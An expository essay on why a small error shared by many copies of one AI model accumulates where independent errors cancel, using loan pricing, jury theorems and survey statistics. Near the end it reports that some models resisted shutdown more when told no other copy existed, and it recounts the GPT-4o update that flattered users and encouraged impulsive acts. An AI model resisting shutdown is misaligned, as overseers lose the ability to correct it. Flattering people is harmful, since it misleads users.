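# Why a widely copied AI model's small bias does not average out

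## Bias, noise and the argument in outline

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Banks can use one to draft loan offers. Suppose one model drafts a million offers, each with an interest rate a tenth of a percentage point higher than the bank's pricing rules call for. Few borrowers would notice, and an auditor who checked a handful of offers would probably find nothing worth reporting. But because every error is in the same direction, borrowers would together pay the bank a large sum more than they should. The loan officers who did this work before the model also made mistakes, many of them bigger than a tenth of a point, but some priced too high and others too low, so much of the error cancelled out over a million loans.

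The comparison draws on the old statistical idea that the average of many independent judgements is usually better than a single one, and on a newer worry that many copies of one AI model do not amount to many independent judgements.

### Two kinds of error

An error is the gap between a judgement and the correct value, positive when the judgement is too high and negative when it is too low. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate bias and noise with teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, who share one rifle and fire one shot each. They call a team biased when its shots land systematically off target. Anyone who has seen a biased team's five shots would bet on a sixth landing in the same area. Noise is scatter, which Harvard Law School's *Noise*, a short notice of their book, defines as "variability in judgments that should be identical". Two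 loan officers who quote different rates to the same applicant on the same day are noisy, even if the average of their quotes is exactly right.

Noise also does harm. LSE's *Book Review* (2022) of the same work notes that noise adds up over many decisions and does not cancel out. This is compatible with the story of the loan officers because the two statements concern different totals. A borrower who pays half a point too much gets nothing back when a stranger pays half a point too little, so the total size of the errors, ignoring their signs, grows with every noisy decision. The bank's income still comes out about right because the overcharge and the undercharge offset each other in the net total. If a bank replaces noisy officers who are right on average with a model that is always a tenth of a point too high, most borrowers may well get a more accurate offer than before, but borrowers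 as a group pay more. The argument about copied models concerns the net total.

### Galton's ox

The best-known demonstration that independent errors cancel comes from a competition at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton discarded 13 entries that were defective or illegible and put the other 787 in order. As he reported in *Vox Populi* (1907), the middle guess was 1,207 pounds, which was 9 pounds, or 0.8 percent, above the actual weight of 1,198. Individual guesses were generally much further off. Half were below 1,162 or above 1,236 pounds, and one in twenty was 1,074 pounds or less.

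Galton's published figures contain mistakes. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the working papers and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the middle guess was 1,208, which was 11 pounds too high. The average of all 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, the same as the ox's weight. The standard deviation of the guesses, the usual measure of spread, was about 62 pounds.

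If a butcher guesses 60 pounds too high and a farmer 60 pounds too low, the average of the two is exact. The average of hundreds of independent guesses comes close to the true value in the same way, as long as the guesses don't share a bias. In the statistical explanation given by *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the errors must spread in equal proportion around the true value. Galton's crowd met that condition only roughly, since the low guesses were further off than the high ones, so an exact average was partly luck.

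It also helped that the competitors wrote their guesses on separate cards, "uninfluenced by oratory and the like" in Galton's words, and that many of them knew cattle. Galton had compared the average competitor to the average voter. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the great majority of entrants in such competitions were probably butchers, farmers and others who estimated the weight of live animals for a living. People who had never handled an ox might have guessed just as independently and still all guessed too low.

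Galton's contest is a single case, and *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) counts it among the anecdotes on which much of the case for crowds has relied. A 1924 laboratory experiment, described in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), gives firmer support. The experimenter, Gordon, had 200 people rank ten items by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 41 percent with the true order, where 100 percent would be a perfect match. The average of all the rankings had a correlation of 94 percent.

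Now suppose one butcher had filled in all 787 cards. The average would have been that butcher's own guess, allowing for some variation from card to card, and more cards would not have brought it any closer to the ox's weight.

### What copies share and where they differ

Whether a million uses of one AI model resemble the crowd or the single butcher depends on what the uses have in common. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a model as an architecture, the plan of the calculation, and a set of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The hardware matters much less. One conversation can pass between servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor can handle several conversations at once. In an April 2024 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described one file that never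 changes, loaded on tens of thousands of identical servers.

A copy is one running instance of a model, with the same weights as every other instance. *The Artificial Self* points out that AI systems can be copied perfectly and that the copies can run in parallel. People can't be copied, so a bank that wants a second loan officer has to train a second person, who will bring different habits and make different mistakes.

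Copies still differ in what surrounds the weights. A deployment is a setting in which copies work, with its own instructions, users and tools, such as a bank's lending desk or a hospital's appointment line. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that anyone who copies an AI agent has to choose how much to copy: the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation), or the whole conversation so far. Copies on the same lending desk share weights and instructions, while copies at different banks may share only the weights. An error caused by one bank's badly written instructions will stay at that bank.

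Chance also makes copies differ. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random. Two copies with the same weights, instructions and applicant can therefore write different offers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Even then, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the services that run these models for users do not give the same output every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result slightly, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is processing. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces further differences to the number and version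 of the processors, and finds that a tiny rounding difference early in an answer can change the rest of a chain of reasoning. In a test that msuiche describes in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, researchers at Thinking Machines sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

Varied wording is weak evidence of varied judgement, though. Eighty offer letters can open in eighty ways and all quote the same excessive rate. The argument about bias depends on how much the rates differ from copy to copy.

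### The premises

The argument has six premises.

1. The error in a judgement splits into a part that all copies of the model share and a private part that belongs to one copy on one occasion.
2. Averaging over copies removes only the private part.
3. Copies of one model share most of their error.
4. The shared part keeps its sign from one deployment to another, so that a model that leans high in one place leans high elsewhere.
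5. The model's outputs become decisions, without people or institutions correcting the error on the way.
6. The people or models that the copies replace shared less of their error.

If all six hold, a small bias in a widely copied model does not average out. The net error grows in proportion to the number of decisions and exceeds that of the many separate judges who made those decisions before, even where each judge was less accurate than the model.

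The first two premises are arithmetic and the other four are questions of fact. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, make a similar point about the hopeful version of the argument, in which developers run many copies of a model and average their answers to get a better answer. They write that this argument is an identity given its premises, so only the truth of the premises is left to test.

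Anyone can make the split in premise 1 by treating the mean error of all copies on one applicant as shared and the rest of each copy's error as private. The shared error has two parts. The average bias is the model's mean error over all the cases it handles, such as the tenth of a point on every loan. The shared case error is the further error that all copies make on a particular case, perhaps because the applicant has an unusual job that the model consistently misclassifies as risky.

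This second division affects how to read premise 2. If a thousand copies price the same loan, averaging their answers leaves both the average bias and the shared case error in place. If a million copies price a million different loans, the case errors raise the price for some applicants and lower it for others, so they can cancel in the total, much as the errors in the guesses about the ox did, but the average bias remains.

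Arithmetic cannot establish the assumption that the private errors are unrelated to one another, but Fortuna and Bertalanič tested it. They put 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, to 15 models in teams of two to thirty copies, and collected 2.51 million answers before any copy saw another's. After they subtracted the mean error for the question and the run, the remaining errors of two copies in a team had almost no correlation (between −0.010 and +0.032, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When they subtracted only the mean error for the question, the correlation rose as high as 0.65 for one model. Some runs had used a different version of the instructions, and copies with the same version erred together. Instructions can therefore give the copies in one deployment a common error in addition to the one that comes from the weights.

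The same experiment bears directly on premise 3. For the median model, the shared case error accounted for about 91 percent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in error. Thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error of a single copy by 1.7 percent. If the copies' errors on each question had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent. These were fairly small models with downloadable weights, running with their extended reasoning switched off, and the questions were hard enough that a single answer was often wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. The shared portion also varies with the task. It was only 76 percent on a set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, where averaging thirty copies of one model reduced the error by more than a fifth. For a model pricing loans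 from complete files, the shared portion could be well outside this range.

Premise 4 is less secure. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically near two million. Copies of such a model would give high estimates in a deployment that handled small quantities and low estimates in one that handled large quantities, even with identical weights, and the errors would partly cancel in a total across both. A bias that adds a little to every interest rate has no such crossover, so the premise has to be checked separately for each bias.

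Premise 5 depends on what happens after the model produces its draft. An officer may correct the rate or sign without reading, and a borrower who gets a high offer may find a cheaper one from another lender, unless that lender uses the same model.

Premise 6 is a comparison, and the alternatives to a single model have shared errors too. Loan officers at one bank, for example, learn from the same manual. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though the human range comes from earlier work that used different questions. The difference in shared error is smaller if the alternative to one model is several models, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models' errors are also correlated, and more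 strongly among the accurate ones.

Correlations alone cannot settle premise 6, because the net total depends on the size of the shared error, not on the fraction of total error that is shared. Suppose the officers' manual sets every rate two tenths of a point too high, and each officer then adds a random error of one full point, up or down. Only a small fraction of the officers' error is shared, but as a group they still overcharge borrowers by twice as much as the model does.

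## What averaging removes and what it leaves

From premises 1 and 2, we can calculate how many decisions it takes for a small bias to outweigh large random errors, and how many independent judges a group of copies is equivalent to.

### The three parts of an error

Write b for the model's average bias, s for the shared case error on one loan and u for the private error of one copy. Every error is then a sum:

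error = b + s + u

The term s is measured from the average bias, so it averages to zero across the loans, and u is measured from the mean error on each loan, so it averages to zero across the copies on that loan.

Suppose b is $50 and the model misreads a freelance violinist's income, so that s on the violinist's loan is $300. One copy has a private error of +$120 and another of −$120, so they overcharge by $470 and $230. The average overcharge is $350, which is b + s, and adding a thousand more copies would not bring the average price closer to the correct one.

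If a thousand copies price a thousand different loans instead, case errors that are unrelated from loan to loan cancel too, and the average error is near $50. Formulas for the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors, describe both situations. In these formulas, σₛ and σᵤ are the standard deviations of the case errors and the private errors, and n is the number of judgements.

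- Many copies, one case: b² + σₛ² + σᵤ²/n
- Many copies, each with a different case: b² + (σₛ² + σᵤ²)/n

Only the terms divided by n shrink as copies multiply.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured all three parts for ten small models on 529 Fermi questions, counting errors in orders of magnitude, so that 1 means a factor of ten. The standard deviation was 0.75 for private errors and 1.96 for case errors. The average biases were smaller. Mistral 7B's, for example, was +0.71, and Qwen3 8B's was −0.04, which is too close to zero to distinguish from no bias. However many copies of either model answered one question, their average would typically be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred. Over hundreds of different questions, on the same logarithmic scale, Mistral's errors would average out to a factor of about five and Qwen's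 to almost nothing.

Case errors cancel only if they are unrelated, and applicants who resemble one another often get similar errors. Suppose a model overcharges 100,000 self-employed applicants by $450 each and undercharges 900,000 others by $50 each. The overcharges and undercharges each total $45 million, so b is zero and the bank's total income is correct, but the self-employed have paid $45 million too much. b also depends on the mix of cases. At a bank where half the applicants are self-employed, the same model would overcharge by $200 on average.

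### A million offers

A tenth of a percentage point on a $50,000 loan is about $50 of interest in the first year. We therefore set b to $50 and give each offer a private error with a standard deviation of $2,000, which is 40 times b. For now, we ignore case errors.

Over n offers, the bias adds up to n × $50. The private errors partly cancel, so their total grows more slowly. Because these errors are unrelated, their variances add, giving the total a variance of n × 2,000² and a standard deviation of √n × $2,000.

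| Offers | Total from the average bias | Typical total from private errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $2,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,600 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $50 million | $2 million |

The bias and noise totals are equal when n × 50 = √n × 2,000, which gives n = (2,000/50)² = 1,600. Beyond 1,600 offers the bias is larger, and at a million offers it is 25 times as large as the noise. Case errors would delay the crossover a little. If they had a standard deviation of $1,500 and were unrelated across applicants, the combined standard deviation would be $2,500. The bias would then exceed the noise after 2,500 offers, and the noise in a million offers would be $2.5 million.

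With the same numbers, an audit can miss the problem. The average error in a sample of 100 offers has a standard error (the standard deviation of an average) of $200, so a $50 bias is too small to detect reliably. To reduce the standard error to $25, half the bias, an auditor would have to check 6,400 offers against the correct price.

Loan officers have average biases too. Suppose a thousand officers make a thousand offers each, and their personal biases are unrelated, centre on zero and have a standard deviation of $500. A typical officer is far more biased than a model with an average bias of $50. But the officers' biases offset one another, so their total is typically 1,000 × $500 × √1,000, or about $16 million, compared with $50 million for the model over the same number of offers. If the bank instead copied one typical officer a thousand times, the total would be about $500 million.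 The amount of cancellation depends on the number of separate biases, which is a thousand for the officers and one for the model.

### Correlated judges and the effective number

Between full independence and exact copying lie judges whose errors are partly related. Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and let ρ be the average error correlation between pairs of judges. The variance of the sum of their errors contains n variances, one for each judge, and n(n−1) covariances, one for each ordered pair. Each covariance averages ρσ². The sum therefore has variance

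nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²

and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

As n grows the second term vanishes and σ²ρ remains. Investors use the same algebra for the risk of a portfolio.

Survey statisticians met this problem long before anyone copied a language model. Interviewers save on travel by questioning ten households in one village instead of ten households in ten villages, but neighbours tend to give similar answers. Kish et al. (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, derive the factor 1 + (n−1)ρ, by which the correlation inflates the variance within such a cluster. The statistician Leslie Kish had named this kind of ratio the design effect in 1965. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, define the effective sample size as the actual size divided by the design effect. Applied to judges, this gives the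 effective number:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

With a correlation of only ρ = 0.05, ten judges are worth 6.9 independent ones, a hundred are worth 16.8, a thousand 19.6, and a million 20. For any positive ρ, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, because n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) ≤ 1/ρ reduces to ρ ≤ 1. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such ceilings for information sources in general, mainly with normally distributed errors, and found that these ceilings "tend to be remarkably low".

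A negative correlation has the opposite effect. The average of two judges with ρ = −0.5 is as precise as the average of four independent ones, because when one errs upward the other tends to err downward. Large groups can make little use of this, since the average correlation among n judges cannot fall below −1/(n−1), which is about −0.000001 for a million judges.

The simple formula assumes that every judge counts equally. Its survey version requires clusters of equal size and equal weights, as Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005) explains, and can be badly wrong without them. In Norway's sample for the first European Social Survey, clusters averaged about 19 respondents, but their sizes varied so much that the correct number to use in the formula was 44. Unequal shares matter in a similar way when several models do the world's work.

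For copies of one model on the same case, ρ is the shared case error's portion of the variance, σₛ²/(σₛ² + σᵤ²), so the floor σ²ρ equals σₛ². With the average bias included, the mean squared error falls toward b² + σ²ρ as the number of copies grows. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this prediction against the teams of one to thirty copies in their Fermi experiment, and on average it came within 0.6 percent of the observed error.

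This prediction applies to copies that answer the same question. When copies handle different cases, the formula uses the correlation between errors on different cases, which may be close to zero even if two copies given the same case make almost identical errors. A bank therefore cannot conclude that its total is wrong from a high ρ measured in the usual way, on a common set of questions.

A low ρ does not mean that the bank's total is right, because calculating a correlation involves subtracting each judge's mean error, which is the bias b. If every judge overcharges by $50 and the rest of each error is independent, then ρ is zero, the effective number of a million judges is a million, and their average is still $50 too high. Raising the bias to $5,000 would change neither ρ nor the effective number. Among the Fermi models, Qwen3 8B had the highest correlation between copies, 0.95, and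 no detectable average bias. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower correlation, 0.84, but overestimated by a factor of about four on average, so it would produce a larger error in a net total over many different questions.

### When the group votes

Many decisions are choices between yes and no, so a group of judges has to vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic theorem about such votes in 1785. It assumes that each voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (for odd numbers, which avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If p is 0.7, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 percent. For a group of 101, the chance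 of a wrong majority is below one in three thousand.

The jury theorem depends mostly on the assumption that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against inferring independence from the fact that voters do not influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts and sat in the same hot courtroom, and any of these can push many of them toward the same mistake. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyses the case where every vote rests on a shared body of evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 1.

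Even when copies of a model run on separate servers and never communicate, their shared weights are a common cause of all their votes. On a given case, each copy has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority vote of a large number of copies will almost certainly be right, and if it is below one half, the vote will almost certainly be wrong. The accuracy of the vote is therefore approximately the fraction of cases on which a single copy is more likely to be right than wrong.

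This fraction can differ a great deal between models with the same average accuracy. A model that is right 80 percent of the time on half of its cases and 60 percent of the time on the other half has an average accuracy of 70 percent, and a large enough vote among its copies will get every case right. Another model might be right 90 percent of the time on six cases in ten and 40 percent of the time on the other four. Its average accuracy is also 70 percent, but a large vote among its copies will get only 60 percent of cases right, so voting lowers its accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a condition that rules this out. For every margin, a voter's chance of being right must exceed one half by that margin at least as often as it falls short by the same margin. The second model breaks this condition because its chance of being right is 40 percent on many cases and 60 percent on none.

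Ladha (1992) described dependence by the average correlation between pairs of votes and showed that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds if this average is small enough. If the correlation shrinks toward zero as the group grows, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right. If the correlation stays fixed, Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its mean, gives a weaker guarantee. For voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, an average correlation below about 0.08 ensures that the majority of a very large group is right more often than one voter, whatever the pattern of dependence. The uneven model's votes have a correlation of about 0.29, which is above that limit.

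To go from a correlation to a definite accuracy requires an assumption about how the errors hang together. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a one-factor normal model, in which each judge has a hidden score on each case:

score = √ρ × U + √(1−ρ) × ξ

U represents how easy the case is and is the same for all judges, while ξ is specific to one judge. U, ξ and the hidden score all follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The correlation between two judges' hidden scores is ρ. A judge answers wrongly when their hidden score falls below a threshold, which is set so that each judge is right with probability p.

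Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse operation, which turns a probability back into a value of x. The threshold is then −Φ⁻¹(p). In a huge group the private parts of the scores balance, so the majority is right whenever √ρ × U is above the threshold. This happens with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.524 and √ρ is 0.632. Their ratio is 0.829, and Φ(0.829) is about 0.80. An unlimited number of judges who are each right 70 percent of the time would therefore be right about 80 percent of the time as a group, instead of the 100 percent predicted by Condorcet's theorem. The figure is 95 percent for ρ = 0.1 and 71 percent for ρ = 0.9.

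Turkmen and colleagues prove that even the best possible rule for combining the votes has the same error floor. They also fitted the model, with a separate correlation for each pair, to the answers of 12 LLMs on medical exam questions. The fitted correlations averaged 0.55, and simulated errors closely matched how often several LLMs got the same question wrong. These correlations are between hidden scores, and they differ from correlations between errors. In the example with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, the correlation between the judges' right-or-wrong results is only about 0.25, so putting a measured error correlation straight into the formula gives too optimistic an answer.

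Experiments with copies of one model support the simpler account, in which a vote converges on the model's most common answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated how often each of 13 models gave each answer to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and used these frequencies to predict the accuracy of majority votes. Their predictions were off by less than half a percentage point on average. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, going from two copies to thirty raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, even though at least one of thirty copies had the right answer 54 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a single copy. Copies with a wrong answer outvoted those with the right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this failure "confabulation consensus" in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*.

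Most of the 13 models had to answer before giving reasons. Two reasoned first, and their copies were less alike, with an average correlation of 0.66 instead of 0.81. Voting among thirty copies raised one model's accuracy by 7.2 points and the other's by 2.8. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so these two probably reflect current practice better, though both are small.

### De Finetti's theorem

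A theorem of Bruno de Finetti explains why copies behave this way. It concerns exchangeable judgements, which means that every reordering of them is equally probable. De Finetti proved that if such a sequence could continue without end, it has the same probabilities as a two-stage process. First a hidden quantity is picked at random, and then each judgement is drawn independently from a distribution that depends only on that quantity.

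A bag holds coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. Someone draws one coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable but not independent, because a run of heads suggests that the coin favours heads and so makes another head more likely. With enough tosses, an observer can learn that coin's probability of heads to any precision, but still won't know the average for the bag, because all the tosses came from one coin.

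Copies of a model with the same instructions and the same case are exchangeable, since swapping one for another changes nothing. The hidden quantity is the distribution of answers that the weights produce for that case. Asking more copies gives a more precise estimate of this distribution, and the average of their answers converges on its mean, which differs from the correct value by b + s. A bank that asks a million copies about the violinist's loan will learn the model's average price almost exactly, but that price will still be $350 too high.

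The theorem also implies that copies working separately on the same case cannot have the negative correlation that would let a small group do better than independent judges. In an endless exchangeable sequence, the covariance of two judgements equals the variance of the hidden mean, and a variance cannot be negative. Larger groups can still be more reliable than smaller ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a jury theorem for interchangeable voters in which, under one further assumption, reliability rises with group size but never reaches certainty.

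### Why huge biased samples mislead

The same combination of a fixed error and a growing number of observations has caused trouble in surveys. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from an exact identity for the error of a sample average. The error is the product of three quantities:

- the correlation, across the whole population, between what people would answer and whether they are in the sample;
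- √((1−f)/f), where f is the fraction of the population in the sample;
- the standard deviation of the answers in the population.

Random sampling keeps the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer close to zero, and closer as the population grows. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, nothing keeps that correlation near zero.

From a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) restates this as a difference of 0.001 in the probability of answering. If one percent of all voters respond, for example, 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters might do so and 1.05 percent of everyone else. One percent of eligible voters is about 2.3 million people, and if the true split is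 even, a sample of that size would put Trump's support about 2.5 percentage points too low. The usual formula would give a standard error of only 0.03 points. By mean squared error, the 2.3 million responses are no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. If the correlation and the fraction of voters who respond stay constant, a larger population makes the survey less accurate relative to a random sample of the same size, because the random sample's error shrinks and the bias does not.

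*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compared two large surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. One, run through Facebook, drew about 250,000 responses a week, and the other, from the Census Bureau, drew about 75,000 every two weeks. By May 2021 the Facebook survey was too high by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau survey by 14, according to Bradley's summary in Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021). The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that in April the Facebook survey's estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A poll of 1,000 people, whose organisers lent tablets to respondents without internet access, was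 close to the official figures.

Meng's identity assumes the recorded answers are true and concerns who gives them, whereas a model's bias is in the answers. Sample size has the same effect in both cases, though. Someone who averaged the million loan offers to estimate the average correct price would calculate a standard error of $2 and be wrong by $50. By mean squared error, the average of the million offers is about as accurate as the average of 1,600 offers from an unbiased model with the same private errors, the same number at which the bias overtook the noise.

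The analyst also cannot find the bias by studying the offers more closely. Meng points out that a sample contains no direct information about its own selection bias. In 2016, that bias could be measured only after the votes were counted. A bank likewise needs correct prices from a source other than the model, for enough loans to distinguish an average error of $50 from noise.

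## When many copies of a model count as one agent

Suppose the bank obtains correct prices for enough loans and finds that the model overcharged by $50 on average. It can then estimate the overcharge on its other loans, because the same model priced those too. If a thousand officers had written the offers, the bank would learn little about the rest by checking one officer's work. In this limited sense, a million copies can count as one agent, which does not imply that they share a plan.

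### A definition

For a given outcome, copies of a model act as one biased agent when their total is wrong by more than chance explains and a single agent with the same dispositions, working in every setting where a copy works, would produce the same total. A disposition is a tendency to respond to certain circumstances in a certain way, such as adding a tenth of a percentage point to a rate. The imaginary agent must work in each setting without any memory of the others, because copies of a model have separate contexts and do not share memory, as *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) points out.

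"The same total" allows for private errors. The overcharge on a million offers is about the same whether a million copies write one offer each or one copy writes them all. The thousand loan officers do not meet the definition, because if one typical officer had done the work of all thousand, the total would have been much further from the correct one than their combined total was.

The definition does not require copies to communicate, coordinate or share a goal. A copy at one bank overcharges its applicants whether or not another copy exists elsewhere, and no copy needs the goal of enriching banks to do so.

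For legal purposes, *How to Count AIs* groups AI systems by their goals, because the law can deter an agent only if the penalty falls on something the agent cares about. It gives the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty is indifferent to Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. The law has to treat them as one agent if both are content as long as either gets what she wants. Total error, however, depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes, whatever their goals. Two shopkeepers who detest each other but both add a pound to every bill overcharge the town as much as one shopkeeper who does the same in two shops. Conversely, several different models could work toward one goal and make quite different mistakes.

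It also does not matter whether a copy regards the others as itself, because its view of them does not change the price of a loan. That view could, however, affect how copies treat one another. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers tell a model about an identical deployment elsewhere, ask whether that deployment is the model itself, and propose it as a replacement. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments in which some models resisted shutdown more when researchers told them that no other copy existed.

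### Same input, same error

Nobody can observe the imaginary single agent, so evidence must come from tests on real copies. The simplest test is to give several copies the same case and compare their errors.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, did this with copies that traded against one another. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, and the price estimates the probability that it is. Such a market is useful largely because different traders make different mistakes. Begin and colleagues used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, as traders. Each copy started with $100 and traded on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with one right and one wrong answer per question. The copies took turns in random order, saw the current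 price, and bet only if their stated confidence was higher than the price.

The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula for the effective number, ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single copy 70.2 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Markets of forty copies did no better.

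The copies might have followed one another, because each could see a price that earlier bets had moved. Begin and colleagues therefore also ran four small models without a market. Copies of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average correlation between different models was 0.40. At that level, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

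Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity between copies to preference training, a late stage in which a model learns to give answers that human or automated raters prefer. They compared models before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the Tulu 3 model with 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. In a pair of models from Princeton it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier model was hardly better than guessing.

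After preference training, copies of the Tulu models that had previously split on a question tended to give the same answer, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy rose from 64 to 67 percent for the smaller model and from 68 to 78 percent for the larger one. The experiment shows little about the direction of errors, since a quiz answer is only right or wrong. Questions about popular misconceptions may also produce more agreement than loan applications would.

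### Swapping copies and updating them

Another test is to swap two copies and see whether anything changes. If two loan officers swap desks, applicants at both desks will get different prices, but if two copies swap desks and each receives the instructions for its new desk, prices should stay the same apart from chance. Anthropic appealed to this kind of sameness in the statement Willison quoted, about one unchanging file, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch.

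Two systems can pass both tests by coincidence, for example because two companies' models learned the same misconception. An update can distinguish such systems from copies of one model, because changing one company's model changes all of its copies but not the other company's model.

OpenAI ran this test unintentionally in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly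 users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week.

The cause was in training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the users whose ratings should have exposed the fault liked it.

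The fault spread through an update that reached every copy, and OpenAI could repair it quickly in the same way. A bank could not retrain a thousand officers overnight, but OpenAI only had to change some instructions and then a file. OpenAI published no figures on how much more often the model flattered people or what they did as a result, so the episode is much better evidence that an update reaches every copy than of the total harm.

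The GPT-4o case also shows why the definition refers to a given outcome. If one user wanted to sell shares and another wanted to buy them, a sycophantic model would have encouraged both. The copies of GPT-4o acted as one biased agent with respect to how often people heard that they were right, but their effects on the number of shares sold could have cancelled out, because the direction of the push depended on the user.

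### Hard cases

Suppose a factory makes thermostats that all read one degree too low, so each heats its house one degree too much. The thermostats do not communicate and have no wishes, yet together they waste as much gas as one such thermostat controlling every house would. They meet the definition, so calling them one agent does not imply that they have a mind. But they fail the update test, because the factory cannot adjust thermostats that are already installed. Passing the three tests is therefore evidence of a shared disposition, but a group can have a shared disposition without passing them all.

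Judges who apply the same flawed rule are a mixed case. Suppose a thousand judges each pass a hundred sentences under a guideline that makes every sentence two months too long. Each judge also has a personal leaning toward severity or leniency, independent of the others', with a standard deviation of six months. The guideline adds 200,000 months in total. The personal leanings mostly offset each other, as the loan officers' did, and typically shift the total by only about 19,000 months. The judges' total is therefore close to that of a single agent who follows the guideline and has no leanings. Copying one typical judge into every courtroom would not give that result, because that judge's leaning would add or remove about 600,000 months. The judges act as one agent only with respect to the guideline, and an appeal court that struck it down would correct that shared error in all of them at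 once.

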